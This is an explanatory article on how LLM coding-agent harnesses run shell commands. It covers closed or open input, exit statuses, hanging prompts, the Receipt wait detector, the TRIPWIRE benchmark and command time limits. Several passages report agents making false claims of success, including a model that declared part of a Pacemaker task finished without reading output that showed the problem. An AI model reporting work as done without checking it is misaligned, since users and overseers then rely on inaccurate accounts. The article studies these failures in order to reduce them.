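# Long-running commands, large outputs and inconsistent tools in LLM agent environments

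## How an agent runs a command and learns what happened

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools, most often a command line, instead of answering in one go. The model only produces text, so a second program has to carry out actions such as changing a file or starting a test suite. This program picks the requested action out of the model's reply, performs it and returns the outcome to the model, repeating the cycle until a reply contains no further requests. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program the harness. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are harnesses that software developers use for daily work.

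A model gets all its information about the machine it is working on through the harness. If a command hangs, fails silently or prints a million lines, the harness often gives the model less information than a person at the same screen would have.

### One tool call from start to finish

Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation gives a small example of this cycle. The tool lets Claude models request commands in Bash, a common shell (a program that reads typed commands and starts other programs). A user asks for a list of the Python files in a directory, and the model replies with a block of structured text that names the tool and the command, `ls *.py`. The command doesn't run until the harness takes it out of the block and runs it. The harness gets back two file names, puts them in a result block with the same identifier as the request, and adds that block to the conversation. It then sends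 the conversation back to the model, which either requests another command or writes its answer.

To run the command, the harness has the operating system start a process, which is a running copy of a program. A process normally has three channels. It reads typed replies from standard input, prints ordinary results to standard output, and prints error messages to standard error. The harness chooses what each channel connects to. Anthropic's sample code joins the two output channels so that an error message appears in the text at the point where the error occurred. When the process ends, it returns a number called its exit status. By convention, 0 means success and other values mean some kind of trouble. The harness waits until the process ends or the harness's own command time limit is reached, whichever comes first.

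The result then goes into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. Harnesses and model providers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, uses logs of their University of Washington group's own work with Claude Code and Codex. In the median step, the model took in about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 875 new ones, then wrote 214. A user's request took 10.8 tool calls on average. The model rereads the history at every step, which accounted for 59.5% of the estimated cost, so a needlessly long output adds to the cost each time the model rereads it.

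When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which may paraphrase or omit details of an early command's output. Summarization happened in 9.7% of the sessions.

Anthropic's documentation includes an important limitation, which is that output reaches the model only when the harness returns the result. An ordinary tool call returns one result at the end, so while an installation is running, the model can't notice that the progress bar has stopped or that a question has appeared, as a person watching could.

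### Four ways to connect to a shell

How much that report can contain depends on how the harness connects to the shell. The simplest connection uses pipes, which carry raw text between programs. The harness starts a new process for each command, reads its output until it exits, and collects the exit status. Claude Code works this way. According to Anthropic's reference, an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) set in one command is not available in the next. A change of directory carries over only if the command ran in the main session's foreground, ended with status 0 and finished inside a permitted directory.

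Harnesses that use pipes usually also close standard input, so a program that tries to read a reply gets an end-of-file marker. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight harnesses launch commands on Linux and found that seven close the input when there is no terminal. The model gets clean text and a definite ending, but it cannot reply to a running program.

A persistent shell session keeps one shell alive across tool calls, so the working directory and variables survive. Because the shell doesn't exit after each command, the tool needs another way to detect that a command has finished. Anthropic's sample code has the shell print a long random string, called a sentinel, after each command and treats everything before the string as that command's output. If the command stops to wait for input, the string never appears and the session stays blocked until something kills it.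 Restarting the session then loses the working directory and variables. The sample code also returns only text, without the exit status, so the model has to judge from the wording of the output whether the command succeeded.

Some programs behave differently or don't work without a terminal. A pseudo-terminal is software that imitates one, so that programs act as if a person were at a screen and keyboard. The harness can then read prompts from login tools such as `ssh` and `sudo`, and the model can type replies in a later call. An extension for Pi, another coding harness, ports this design from Codex. Its makers say that each call opens a session and returns after a bounded wait with the output so far and a session number, which the model can use to type more or look again. The pseudo-terminal is an option for interactive programs. In Yang and colleagues' data, Codex has closed input in the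 launch tests but is the example of a pseudo-terminal in an analysis of benchmark runs. This is probably because Codex can use either connection.

A terminal multiplexer, such as tmux, keeps a terminal session alive between tool calls and gives the model the arrangement closest to a person's. *Terminus-2*, from Harbor, the framework that runs the benchmark Terminal-Bench, documents a harness built entirely on tmux. The model's only tool is a tmux session, in which it can send keystrokes, scroll, move through menus with the arrow keys, and start a second shell if the first is stuck. After a delay chosen by the model, the harness returns whatever is on the screen, whether or not the command has finished. The model can therefore see and answer a question from a program. It is harder for the model to tell when a command has ended, because it has to recognise that the shell's prompt has come back.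 If it wants the exit status, it has to type a command that prints it.

With pipes, an agent knows for certain when a command has ended but can't see its progress. A multiplexer generally lets the agent watch the command run but leaves it less certain about when the command has ended. In records from Terminal-Bench 2.0, Yang and colleagues counted 0.7% of calls through pipes as not returned, against 6.0% through multiplexers. The gap overstates the trouble with multiplexers, because the count includes healthy commands that are still running when the chosen delay ends.

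### What silence and a zero can hide

Shell conventions developed for people who watch their programs run. A frozen program prints nothing, but so does a successful `cp`, which copies a file. At a terminal, a person can easily tell them apart because the prompt comes back after `cp`, but in a text transcript both can look like empty space. Joshi notes that empty output also looks like failure, and describes a simple fix in which the harness sends a message such as "(completed with no output)" instead of a blank.

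Exit statuses have a similar weakness. The search program `grep` ends with status 1 when it finds no match, even though this isn't an error. Claude Code treats status 1 as a valid result for a short list of programs, including `grep`, `find`, `diff` and `test`, and as a failure for all others. Anthropic names `pgrep`, which searches running processes, as one of the programs left out, so the model receives "no match" as a normal result from `grep` but as an error from `pgrep`.

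A more serious problem is that a command can return status 0 without doing what was requested. With the option `-i`, the deletion command `rm` asks for confirmation before it removes a file. If the harness has closed the input, `rm` reads end of file instead of an answer, keeps the file and ends with status 0. `rm` does not treat this as an error, because nobody confirmed the deletion. Yang and colleagues ran 156 command lines that ask for some kind of input with their input closed, and 18 returned status 0 without doing what the command requested. One was `docker system prune`, a clean-up command, which removed nothing. They define the "return assumption" as the belief that a tool call returns within a bounded time and with its requested action finished. Most agents have to rely on this assumption because the tool result usually gives them no better evidence.

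A single status may also cover several programs. When a command line pipes one program's output to another, Bash by default reports only the last program's status. If a model runs a test suite and pipes the output through `tail` to keep only the final lines, the status is that of `tail`, which almost always succeeds. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab*, found that 84.2% of Claude's shell calls contained more than one program. When Yang and colleagues replayed stalled commands from public benchmark runs with the input closed, 41 returned status 0, and 6 of those had printed a failure that the status did not reflect because of a pipe.

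### How much of an agent's work this is

The second release of the Washington data, which SyFI TraceLab hosts, covers 52 users and 743,819 tool calls. Shell commands were the largest part of what these agents did, making up 56.9% of the calls and 56.6% of the time spent in tools. The two percentages are close partly because the time figure includes Codex's later waits on commands already running, while the call count includes only launches. The logs also come from one circle of researchers and developers, who may run longer experiments than most programmers do.

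| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Shell calls | 158,610 | 264,670 |
| Programs per call, on average | 5.62 | 1.53 |
| Calls with only one program | 15.3% | 71.2% |
| Python's share of programs started | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Python's share of measured run time | over half | 35.7% |

Most of the programs search, slice or print text and finish within milliseconds. The few Python scripts take up much of the running time. Zhu and colleagues could time a program only when it was alone in its call, so the figure for Claude leaves out about 85% of its calls. Codex's figure covers a much larger share of its calls and supports the same conclusion.

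In the first release, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but took 85% of the total tool time. The median call took 0.3 seconds, so a harness can handle the typical call well and still mishandle the builds, experiments and test suites that a task depends on.

### What a benchmark run measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark for command-line work, has 89 tasks. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The container is an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs, so every attempt starts from the same state. The agent gets the instruction and the container but never the tests or the solution, as Huang, Hua and colleagues specify for tasks of this type in *Is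 Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026).

The agent works until it declares itself finished or hits a limit. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list the usual limits as caps on steps, cost or time. The task time limit covers the whole attempt, while the command time limit covers one command. A final check follows, which in Harbor's format is a test script that examines the result and writes a numerical reward. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a pass rate of 58.33% for GPT-5.5 in an unmodified Terminus 2, or 21 of 36 tasks. On a set that small, failing one task because of an unanswered prompt lowers the pass rate by 2.8 percentage points.

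Leaderboards list scores under the model's name, but each score depends on both the model and its harness. The harness in Huang and colleagues' experiments limits the length of a reply, truncates long output (cuts it to a fixed size) and stops waiting for a command after a set time. Any of these limits can determine whether a run passes. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025), which announced the predecessor of Terminus 2, argues that commercial harnesses are poorly suited to measuring models because some stop to ask for a user's approval, some accept only one company's models, and most run inside the same container whose broken network or missing packages the agent is supposed to repair. Terminus runs outside the container and accepts almost any model.

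Running every model in a common harness makes comparisons fairer, but the harness can still favor some models over others. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that providers' training can lower their models' performance in open-source harnesses. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on tasks built around commands that prompt for input. When they changed only what standard input was connected to, one model moved from seventh place to third.

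Four faults in this process cause many of the problems: commands wait for input that nobody gives, commands keep running past their time limits, outputs are longer than the model can read, and shell and file tools don't behave as the model expects.

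## Commands that wait for input nobody gives

Many command-line programs were designed for a person at the keyboard and stop partway to request input, such as a confirmation, a password or a commit message. A harness often has nobody to pass the request to, so the result depends on what it has connected to standard input. The program waits if standard input is open, but if it is closed, the program usually continues without a reply or fails.

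The return assumption can fail in both cases. A program that waits for input doesn't return within a bounded time. A program that carries on without it may return promptly but not do its job. Yang and colleagues call this a "false return" when the status is 0 but the requested action hasn't happened. A false return concerns one command, but it can lead to a false success, which is the agent's mistaken claim that a whole task succeeded. The agent can still catch the problem if it checks the result, for example by listing the directory after a deletion.

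### One prompt, three connections

Suppose an agent runs `rm -i old.log`. The program prints a prompt to confirm the deletion, then tries to read a reply from standard input.

With closed input, as in the earlier example, `rm` keeps the file and returns status 0.

If the input is an open pipe, the harness holds the writing end open but sends nothing. A reply could still arrive, so the operating system suspends `rm`, which uses no processor time and prints nothing more until someone writes to the pipe or stops the program. Anthropic's sample code for a persistent shell starts Bash with such a pipe as its input. Programs started from that shell inherit the pipe, so a waiting program can read the harness's next command as its reply.

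With a pseudo-terminal, `rm` waits in the same way, but other programs behave differently because they detect a terminal. A pager, which shows long text one screen at a time, stops and waits for a key at a terminal, though it normally copies the text straight through when there isn't one.

To find out how common each outcome is, Yang and colleagues built LITMUS, a catalogue of 158 command lines from 77 programs, all chosen because they prompt for input. They ran each one three times per connection with nobody replying, stopped it after 8 seconds if it was still running, and checked whether the requested action had happened.

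| Outcome without a reply | Closed input | Open pipe | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Fails with a non-zero status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returns status 0 without the requested action | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acts without the confirmation it normally requires | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Completes without needing the reply | 31 | 13 | 2 |
| Command lines with a result | 156 | 157 | 125 |

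The terminal column has fewer results mainly because 33 of the command lines run on Windows, where the experiment had no terminal condition.

Almost all the commands hang when run at a terminal. Closing the input prevents most of the hangs, and about half of the commands then fail openly, so the agent can see that something went wrong. The problem cases are the 18 commands that skip their action and the 12 that act without permission. One of the 12 is `ssh-keygen`, which creates login keys and, with its input closed, writes a key with an empty passphrase.

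What a command does without an answer depends heavily on what it asks for. Of 32 commands that asked for passwords or other credentials, 26 failed openly with closed input and none falsely reported success with status 0. Of 47 that asked for confirmation, 10 skipped the action and returned status 0, and 5 went ahead unconfirmed. A program can't log in without a password, but it can treat a missing answer to a confirmation as a no. These commands were chosen because they prompt for input, so the shares aren't estimates of how often an agent's ordinary commands go wrong.

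### What harnesses connect

Yang and colleagues tested eight harnesses, and all except Terminus 2 close a plain command's input when no terminal is attached. The harnesses differ more when a person starts them from a terminal.

| Harness | What a command's input connects to when the harness runs in a terminal |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nothing (closed) |
| Codex CLI | Nothing (closed) |
| OpenCode | Nothing (closed) |
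| Goose | Nothing (closed), but the user's terminal stays reachable |
| Gemini CLI | A terminal that the harness creates |
| Aider | A terminal that the harness creates |
| mini-SWE-agent | The user's own terminal |
| Terminus 2 | A terminal multiplexer |

Claude Code makes an exception to its policy and leaves an open pipe when the command contains a here-document, a block of text written directly into the command line, usually to create a file. In logs from six developers at one company, 18.5% of Claude Code's Bash calls contained one. Claude Code also sets the editor for `git` to a dummy program so that `git` doesn't open a real one. An interactive `git rebase` then combines commits and returns 0 without anyone having reviewed the plan that the editor would have shown.

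Zahavi and Wotherspoon (2025), in *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI*, announced that Gemini CLI would run commands in a pseudo-terminal and show the live screen to the user, who can press a key combination and type into the program. The user can then edit a file in `vim` or answer a setup script without leaving the harness, but the command still waits if nobody is there to type.

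Passwords are awkward under most of these designs. According to Docker's documentation for its agent tools, a `sudo` command that needs a password hangs by default until it times out, because the shell has no controlling terminal. The agent then usually gives up and prints instructions for the user to follow.

A command can also wait for input without asking a question. A bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Agent shell hangs on rg invocations without an explicit path*, describes a ripgrep (`rg`) search that had run for 19 minutes but used only a hundredth of a second of processor time. When ripgrep is given no path, it searches the current directory if its input is a terminal. Cursor had connected the input to a socket, a two-way channel between programs, so ripgrep waited for text to search. The same command took 1.81 seconds in an ordinary terminal. Adding a dot (the current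 directory) as the path fixed the hang.

The user most recently saw the ripgrep problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but believed that many other models had it too. This is plausible, because Cursor's tool description recommended `rg` without telling the model to include a path. The command looked correct, and the result contained no prompt to explain the delay.

### How often agents run into this

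Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls that waited for input in three public collections of agent runs, which total 89,047 trajectories. The most common cause, with 339 calls, was Corepack, a helper for the JavaScript runtime Node.js that requires confirmation before it downloads the package manager pnpm. In another 127 calls, `git` waited for a password, a user name, approval of an unfamiliar server's key, or a keypress in its pager.

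These waits were rare. Two of the three collections alone contain about 2.3 million shell calls, so fewer than 0.06% of all calls waited, and at most 1.5% of the trajectories contained a wait. But this method doesn't find false returns, which are more common when a harness closes the input, while waits are few.

A broader study also suggests that unanswered prompts are a minor cause of failure overall. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They attributed 8.8% of the decisive errors to external obstacles that blocked the agent, a category much wider than unanswered prompts. The figure may be too low because they excluded 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mostly due to infrastructure and harness conditions.

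A wait in a persistent terminal can take up a large part of the run. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a terminal that stayed stuck for 82 minutes while Claude Opus 4.6 was working in Terminus 2 on a task about how flies walk. The model guessed that the shell was still inside a here-document or waiting for input. It tried to end the here-document, then reported that the terminal was completely unresponsive. The session eventually recovered. It is unclear from the record which guess was right, and an earlier script may simply have been slow.

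Here-documents are likely to cause this problem because the shell keeps reading input until it sees a specified closing word. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a benchmark of code-breaking tasks, explains in its agent instructions how that word can get lost. If another program still holds the terminal, the operating system stores about 4 kilobytes of typed text in a buffer and silently drops the rest, often from the middle of a line. The closing word is lost with the dropped text, so the shell keeps waiting for it. The instructions tell the agent to look for a fresh shell prompt before pasting anything and to keep each block to a few kilobytes.

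An agent can recognize that a command is waiting for input and still fail to get out of it. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes an "execution deadlock" in its 32-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model correctly identified that it was stuck in a here-document, typed the letters `EOF`, recognized that it was still stuck, and didn't try another way to exit.

Huang and colleagues describe a task that used Pacemaker, software that keeps services running across a cluster of Linux machines, and required five fault-injection operations in a given order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna sent all five to Terminus 2 in a single turn. The first command lacked the flag for automatic confirmation, so it waited for input and took the commands typed after it as that input. As a result, the log recorded the operations in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna declared that part of the task finished without reading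 the output, where it might have noticed the problem.

The model left out the flag and skipped the check, both avoidable mistakes. The harness made the first mistake worse by continuing to send input while the program was waiting for an answer.

### Detecting a wait from system calls

A harness could warn the agent if it knew that a program was waiting for input. A lack of output is poor evidence of this, since a long calculation may also print nothing. A prompt in the output is better evidence, but some prompts never reach the output, and ripgrep had no prompt.

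Yang and colleagues' tool, Receipt, looks at the operating system's records instead. A program reads, writes or waits by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ten times a second, Receipt samples each thread's current system call and the descriptors that call is waiting on. A thread is a separately running part of a program, and descriptors are the numbers that programs use for open files, pipes, terminals and network connections.

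A thread becomes a candidate for an input wait when

s ∈ S, and D ∩ C ≠ ∅, and D ∩ F = ∅.

Here *s* is the thread's current system call, and *S* is the set of calls that read input or wait for it. *D* is the set of descriptors the call is waiting on. *C* contains the inputs the harness controls, which are the command's input pipe and terminal. *F* contains descriptors that something else could make readable, such as a network connection or a pipe from another program.

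For `rm -i`, *s* is a read and *D* contains only standard input, so all three conditions hold. A download doesn't meet them because it waits on a network connection, which belongs to *F*. A program that waits for the keyboard and the network at once doesn't meet them either, because a message from the network could wake it without input from the agent.

Receipt confirms a candidate only if, for one second, the condition holds, the command prints nothing and the thread uses almost no processor time. Programs such as `sudo` can relay input through a second terminal, so Receipt adds that terminal to *C* and checks again. When the program is reading from a terminal, Receipt also determines what kind of input it expects: a visible line, a hidden password, single keys or full-screen interaction. It then gives the agent a report with the program's name, the last line of output as the likely prompt,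 and a note on whether Receipt stopped the program. The report marks any earlier effects of the command as unverified.

In a test on 120 Linux commands that prompt for input, Receipt reported a wait for 85.0% of them when they ran under a terminal, typically after 1.1 seconds. It raised no false alarm on 119 comparison commands, which included long computations, pauses and network waits. Of the 18 commands that it didn't report, 15 exited or acted without waiting when Receipt launched them. The other three were `npm` commands that drew a moving spinner, so they never went a full second without output.

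The alternatives to Receipt did worse. Two text-based detectors, which read the last 160 characters of output, found 66.7% and 68.3% of the waits. A watchdog that stops any command after one second without output was as fast as Receipt but ended 82 of the 119 healthy commands. The process inspector in the harness built by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, works more like Receipt. It checks whether a program is waiting on standard input, but it misses programs that read a password directly from the terminal. After seven seconds, Receipt had confirmed 37 waits that the inspector had not found, and the inspector had found one that Receipt had not confirmed.

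Such a detector is fast enough to use. In a commercial agent product, the checks took a median of 0.54 milliseconds per shell call on Linux and less on Windows.

### Why the order of typing matters

A persistent terminal creates a further problem because the harness's input goes to whichever program is reading at that moment. One of Yang and colleagues' test tasks is to add a column to a database while keeping its three existing rows. The migration script finds an unexpected extra column and stops to ask whether to rebuild the database, which would destroy the rows. The agent has already sent Terminus 2 two commands in one batch, the first to run the script and the second, `cd ..`, to move up a directory, so the script receives `cd ..` as the answer to its question.

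Terminus 2 types the first command, waits as long as the agent specified, and types the second. By then the script is waiting for an answer to a question the agent hasn't seen, so it takes `cd ..` as the reply and rebuilds the database.

Interrupting the script as soon as it waits would prevent this, but it creates another race condition. If the agent's real answer is already on its way, the interruption ends the script and the shell tries to run the answer as a command. The script might also exit by itself just before the interruption. The harness therefore has to coordinate typing, interrupting and reporting.

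Receipt's rule is that a keystroke may go through only when

c = |E|, and if r = blocked, then seen is true.

*E* is the list of reports Receipt has issued, |*E*| is their number, and *c* is how many the agent has read. The value *r* records whether a program is blocked waiting for input, and *seen* records whether the agent has seen that program's question. If a report is unread, Receipt postpones the agent's keystrokes. If the question is unseen, Receipt holds the keystrokes and shows them to the agent with the question. In the migration task, the agent reads that its `cd ..` is on hold and answers `n`, so the rows are kept.

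Receipt has a separate rule for replies of the wrong form, such as a shell command sent to a password prompt. It holds such a reply the first time, explains why, and delivers it if the agent sends it again. Receipt interrupts a waiting program only when the agent's batch has no more input scheduled. Just before interrupting, it checks that the program is still in the same system call.

Yang and colleagues checked these rules with two model checkers, programs that explore every possible order of events in a simplified version of a system. Five of the seven required properties failed without the rules, and none failed with them. The proof covers the simplified model, in which the last check and the interruption happen as a single step, but tests with real tmux sessions and processes also passed.

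### What an unanswered prompt costs

To measure the effect on agents, Yang and colleagues built TRIPWIRE, a benchmark of 25 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same instructions and hidden check of the final state. They differ in one detail, such as a configuration file or command alias, that makes the required program prompt for input in the "trap" version but not in the "control" version. Any difference in results should therefore come from the prompt for input.

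Five models each attempted the first 15 pairs three times in mini-SWE-agent, giving 225 trap runs per input connection. The harness stopped any command still running after 30 seconds. One of the four conditions used Receipt's detector and interruptions but replaced its detailed report with a one-line notice, to separate the value of the interruption from the value of the information.

| Condition, 225 trap runs each | Successes | False successes | Median run time | Tokens |
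|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
| Receipt with a one-line notice | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 million |
| Receipt with its full report | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

With a plain terminal, agents used 2.9 times as many tokens on the trap tasks as on the controls, because they waited, retried and looked for explanations. Closed input used fewer tokens but led to the most false claims of success. Receipt cut those from 34 to 9. It used 24.4% fewer tokens than a plain terminal, though still about 80% more than closed input.

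The statistical evidence for the improvement is reasonable but comes from only 15 tasks. Compared with closed input, false successes fell on 8 tasks, rose on 1 and did not change on 6. The average reduction was 11.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 20.9 from resampling the tasks.

How much Receipt adds to a simpler method depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest of the five on these traps under a plain terminal, the comparison looks like this:

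| Condition, 45 runs of each version | Control successes | Trap successes | False successes on traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 45 | 33 | 6 |
| Plain terminal | 45 | 40 | 2 |
| Terminal with a text-based hint | 44 | 41 | 2 |
| Outcome monitor | 41 | 30 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's inspector | 40 | 35 | 3 |
| Receipt with a one-line notice | 44 | 40 | 0 |
| Receipt with its full report | 45 | 40 | 1 |

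The outcome monitor, a method published by other researchers, compares each tool result with patterns learned from past runs and adds a warning when the result doesn't fit. It didn't help here. With the text-based hint, a message that the command seems to be waiting, the agent solved one more trap than with Receipt. But the hint appears only at the 30-second limit, so the median trap run took 109 seconds instead of 51.

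The full report did less well with three further models, which Yang and colleagues used only for rankings. In total, these models had 94 successes and 9 false successes with the full report, and 102 and 6 with the one-line notice. Both versions did far better than closed input, which had 66 successes and 33 false successes. Across all eight models, there is therefore fairly consistent evidence for detecting the wait and stopping it early, but not for explaining it in detail.

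Llama-3.3-70B, one of those extra models, is the one that moved from seventh place to third when only the input connection changed. It succeeded in 25 of 45 runs with closed input and 32 of 45 under a plain terminal. Under the terminal, second place had 33 successes and the two models tied for fifth had 29, so a few runs could rearrange the middle of the table. Whatever the exact places, an increase of seven successes from changing the input connection is large enough to matter in a comparison.

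In Terminus 2, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed 17 of the 25 traps without Receipt, 20 with the one-line notice and all 25 with the full report. The full report has a clearer advantage in this harness, where typed text can go to the wrong program. These results come from one run per task with one model.

TRIPWIRE's results don't carry over directly to current agents, because all eight models it tested are open-weight models from January 2025 or earlier. Newer models can probably use more of the flags that avoid input prompts and may check their work more often. The GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus cases show that newer models still get stuck, but individual cases don't establish how often this happens.

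The tasks are also unusual by design, because each one puts a prompt in front of the action that determines the score. When Yang and colleagues replayed recorded waits from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 70 recurred, across 28 tasks, and none of those tasks had a confirmation prompt guarding the requested action. TRIPWIRE therefore measures how much damage such a prompt can do, but not how often one appears. The same team built both the benchmark and the remedy, which could favor Receipt. They tried to limit this by freezing the detector before writing the last 10 task pairs, all of which Receipt then completed in Terminus 2.

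### Flags, settings and closed input

The simplest remedy is to keep the program from asking for input. Many programs have a flag that supplies the answer in advance, and a harness's instructions can tell the model to use it. In *Fix issue where agent gets stuck at interactive commands*, Gemini CLI developer gundermanc (2026) added an instruction to use non-interactive flags for all shell commands, after an earlier change to the instructions had only partly worked. The new change included an automated test, which covers only one program, the JavaScript test runner vitest.

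An instruction of this kind is easy to add and would probably have prevented the Pacemaker failure. It relies on the model predicting that a command will prompt for input, which is difficult when the prompt comes from a configuration file or an unexpected column in a database. Yang and colleagues tested several ways to predict waits from the command text and the program's help pages. The best reached an average precision of 0.477 for pipes and 0.395 for terminals, where 1 is perfect. A stronger model might do better, but some of the necessary information isn't in the command.

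Passing a flag can also approve an action that nobody meant to approve. *Antigravity Issue*, a forum thread about Google's Antigravity coding tool, includes a suggestion to use the flag `--accept-data-loss` to get past a confirmation in the database tool Prisma. This is fine for a disposable test database. But in the migration task, where the correct answer was no, an automatic yes would have destroyed the rows the agent was supposed to keep.

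Environment settings work without any action by the model. Some programs stop prompting when a variable such as `CI` indicates an automated build, and `DEBIAN_FRONTEND` can stop Debian's package tools from asking questions. None of the eight harnesses set either variable. Yang and colleagues applied all the settings that the harnesses do use to the 70 recurring waits and prevented 30 of them.

Closing the input ended all 70 waits, but 12 of the commands then returned status 0 without doing their work. Closing it is still a sensible default for ordinary benchmark work, since most of the waits came from downloads, logins and pagers rather than decisions about data. Telling the agent to verify the goal before finishing helps a little. With that instruction, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 35 of 45 traps under closed input instead of 33, and its false successes fell from 6 to 5.

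Prompts that protect data or require a secret need an actual answer. The harness can pass the question to a person if one is available. For example, Docker's agent tools have an optional setting that shows the user a masked field when `sudo` needs a password, then passes the password privately to the program. If the agent is running unattended, the harness has to show it the question before typing anything else into the terminal.

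## Commands that outlive their time limit

A command that needs no input can still run longer than the harness waits. Builds, test suites and package installations often take minutes, and from the outside a slow command looks much like a stuck one. When the time limit passes, the harness can kill the command, move it to the background, or return control to the model while the command keeps running.

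A command keeps running both in the background and after a plain return. A harness with background tasks tracks the command and notifies the model when it ends, whereas after a plain return the model has to check whether the command has ended.

Suppose an agent starts a software build that takes 40 minutes, in a harness with a limit of 120 seconds.

### Killing the build

On Linux and similar systems, a harness ends a process by sending it a signal. SIGTERM is a request to end, which a program can handle by saving its work and deleting temporary files before it exits, but which it can also ignore. A program can't ignore SIGKILL, because the kernel ends the process immediately, without any clean-up. A well-designed harness sends SIGTERM first, waits a few seconds, and sends SIGKILL only if the process is still running.

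In a typical build, the shell starts a build tool, which starts many compilers as child processes. If the harness signals only the shell, the compilers can keep running and writing files after the harness has reported to the model that the command is over. Harnesses can avoid this by starting each command in its own process group, a set of processes that can all receive one signal. That signal still misses any child process that has moved to another group.

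The harness usually keeps whatever the build printed in its first two minutes. Many programs collect their output in memory and write it in blocks when it goes to a pipe, so killing the build can lose the last lines, which would have shown where it stopped. If the model piped the build through `tail`, there may be no output, because `tail` prints nothing until its input ends. The shell tool in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) comes with instructions for the model not to pipe long commands through `tail` or `grep`, but to run them in the background, send the output to a file and read the file afterwards.

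The model's information about a killed command depends on the message it gets. *CodeTracer* (2026) includes a prompt template that repeats the command and states that it "timed out and has been killed". This message makes clear that the process has ended, but not what it changed before then. A killed installation, for example, may leave a package half configured, and the model has to inspect the machine to find out.

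Many build tools keep the pieces they have finished, so a second attempt continues from there, but even with no lost work the build would need 20 two-minute attempts. A build that starts from scratch every time will never finish within the limit, so the model has to raise the limit, if the harness allows it, or start the build in the background itself.

These numbers are for an absolute limit, which counts from the start of the command. An idle limit counts from the last output. Gemini CLI, for example, sends SIGTERM after 300 seconds without output. The 40-minute build would keep running under this limit if it printed a line for every file, but it would be killed if linking at the end took six minutes and printed nothing. A stuck program that keeps drawing a spinner would never reach the limit.

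A harness can use both kinds of limit, for example 60 seconds without output and 600 seconds in total. This ends silent hangs quickly and limits how long noisy ones can run. The harness would still kill the example build within ten minutes, so it also needs a way to run long jobs.

### Moving the build to the background

*Sema Code* (2026), which describes an engine for building coding agents into other software, gives three objections to killing a command at its time limit. Doing so destroys the process, discards its partial output, and can leave the shared shell blocked, so later commands fail too.

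When a command reaches its time limit, the engine instead detaches the whole shell session and transfers it, with its temporary output files, to a background manager. The agent gets a new main shell and can then request a snapshot of the command's output or stop the process. When the process ends, the engine adds a notification to the model's context.

In the example, the build tool, the compilers and the output all survive. After two minutes, the model can do other work during the remaining 38. It has to account for the unfinished build, since tests it runs in the meantime may use the old version of the program.

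Joshi turns this choice into a rule that a harness builder can test. Every call must return to the model within its time limit. If a command runs past the limit, the harness either kills it and reports this in the result, or moves it to the background and tracks it until the harness has reported that the command ended. The harness also needs a list of background commands, so that when a user presses Stop it can kill the current turn's process groups without killing commands from earlier turns.

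### Returning while the build runs

The agent instructions in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) describe a "soft timeout". When a command reaches it, the tool returns an exit status of -1 and leaves the process running. Linux programs return statuses from 0 to 255, so -1 can't be the status of a finished program. In its next call, the model can send an empty command to collect more output, send text to the program, or send Ctrl-C and rerun the command with a longer limit.

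The build and its compilers keep running, but the model has to check whether they have finished. The 40-minute build takes 20 calls if each call waits 120 seconds, and 240 if each waits 10 seconds. The median step in the logs of Zhu and colleagues carries about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, so even 20 calls would make the model process about 2.4 million tokens for very little new information.

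Longer waits inside the tool reduce this cost. *BOXBOX* (2026), which covers harnesses that revise their own code, includes the case of an agent speeding up Clippy, a code checker for the programming language Rust. The command tool kept returning before builds and benchmarks had finished, and each return cost another model call. The revised harness waits for

W = min(B, max(d, 180)) seconds,

where *d* is the wait set for that command and *B* is the harness's ceiling for any blocking call. The tool still returns as soon as it sees that the command has finished. If the command hasn't finished after *W* seconds, the model gets a snapshot of its progress. With *W* at 180, the example build would take 14 calls.

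Codex allows longer waits for later checks than for the first call. OpenAI's *config sample* sets the default maximum at five minutes for a check that sends no input, so nine calls could cover the build.

### Default limits

Yang and colleagues connected eight harnesses on Linux to a scripted model server and recorded what each one did with a command that ran too long.

| Harness and version | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
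|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.292 | 120 s | The command moves to the background |
| Codex CLI 0.160.1 | 10 s | The tool returns and the command continues |
| Gemini CLI 0.63.0 | 300 s without output | SIGTERM |
| OpenCode 1.18.35 | 120 s | SIGTERM |
| mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 | 30 s | SIGKILL |
| Goose 1.30.0 | None | The harness keeps waiting |
| Aider 0.86.2 | None | The harness keeps waiting |
| Terminus 2 (Harbor 0.24.0) | None | The tool returns after the delay the model chose |

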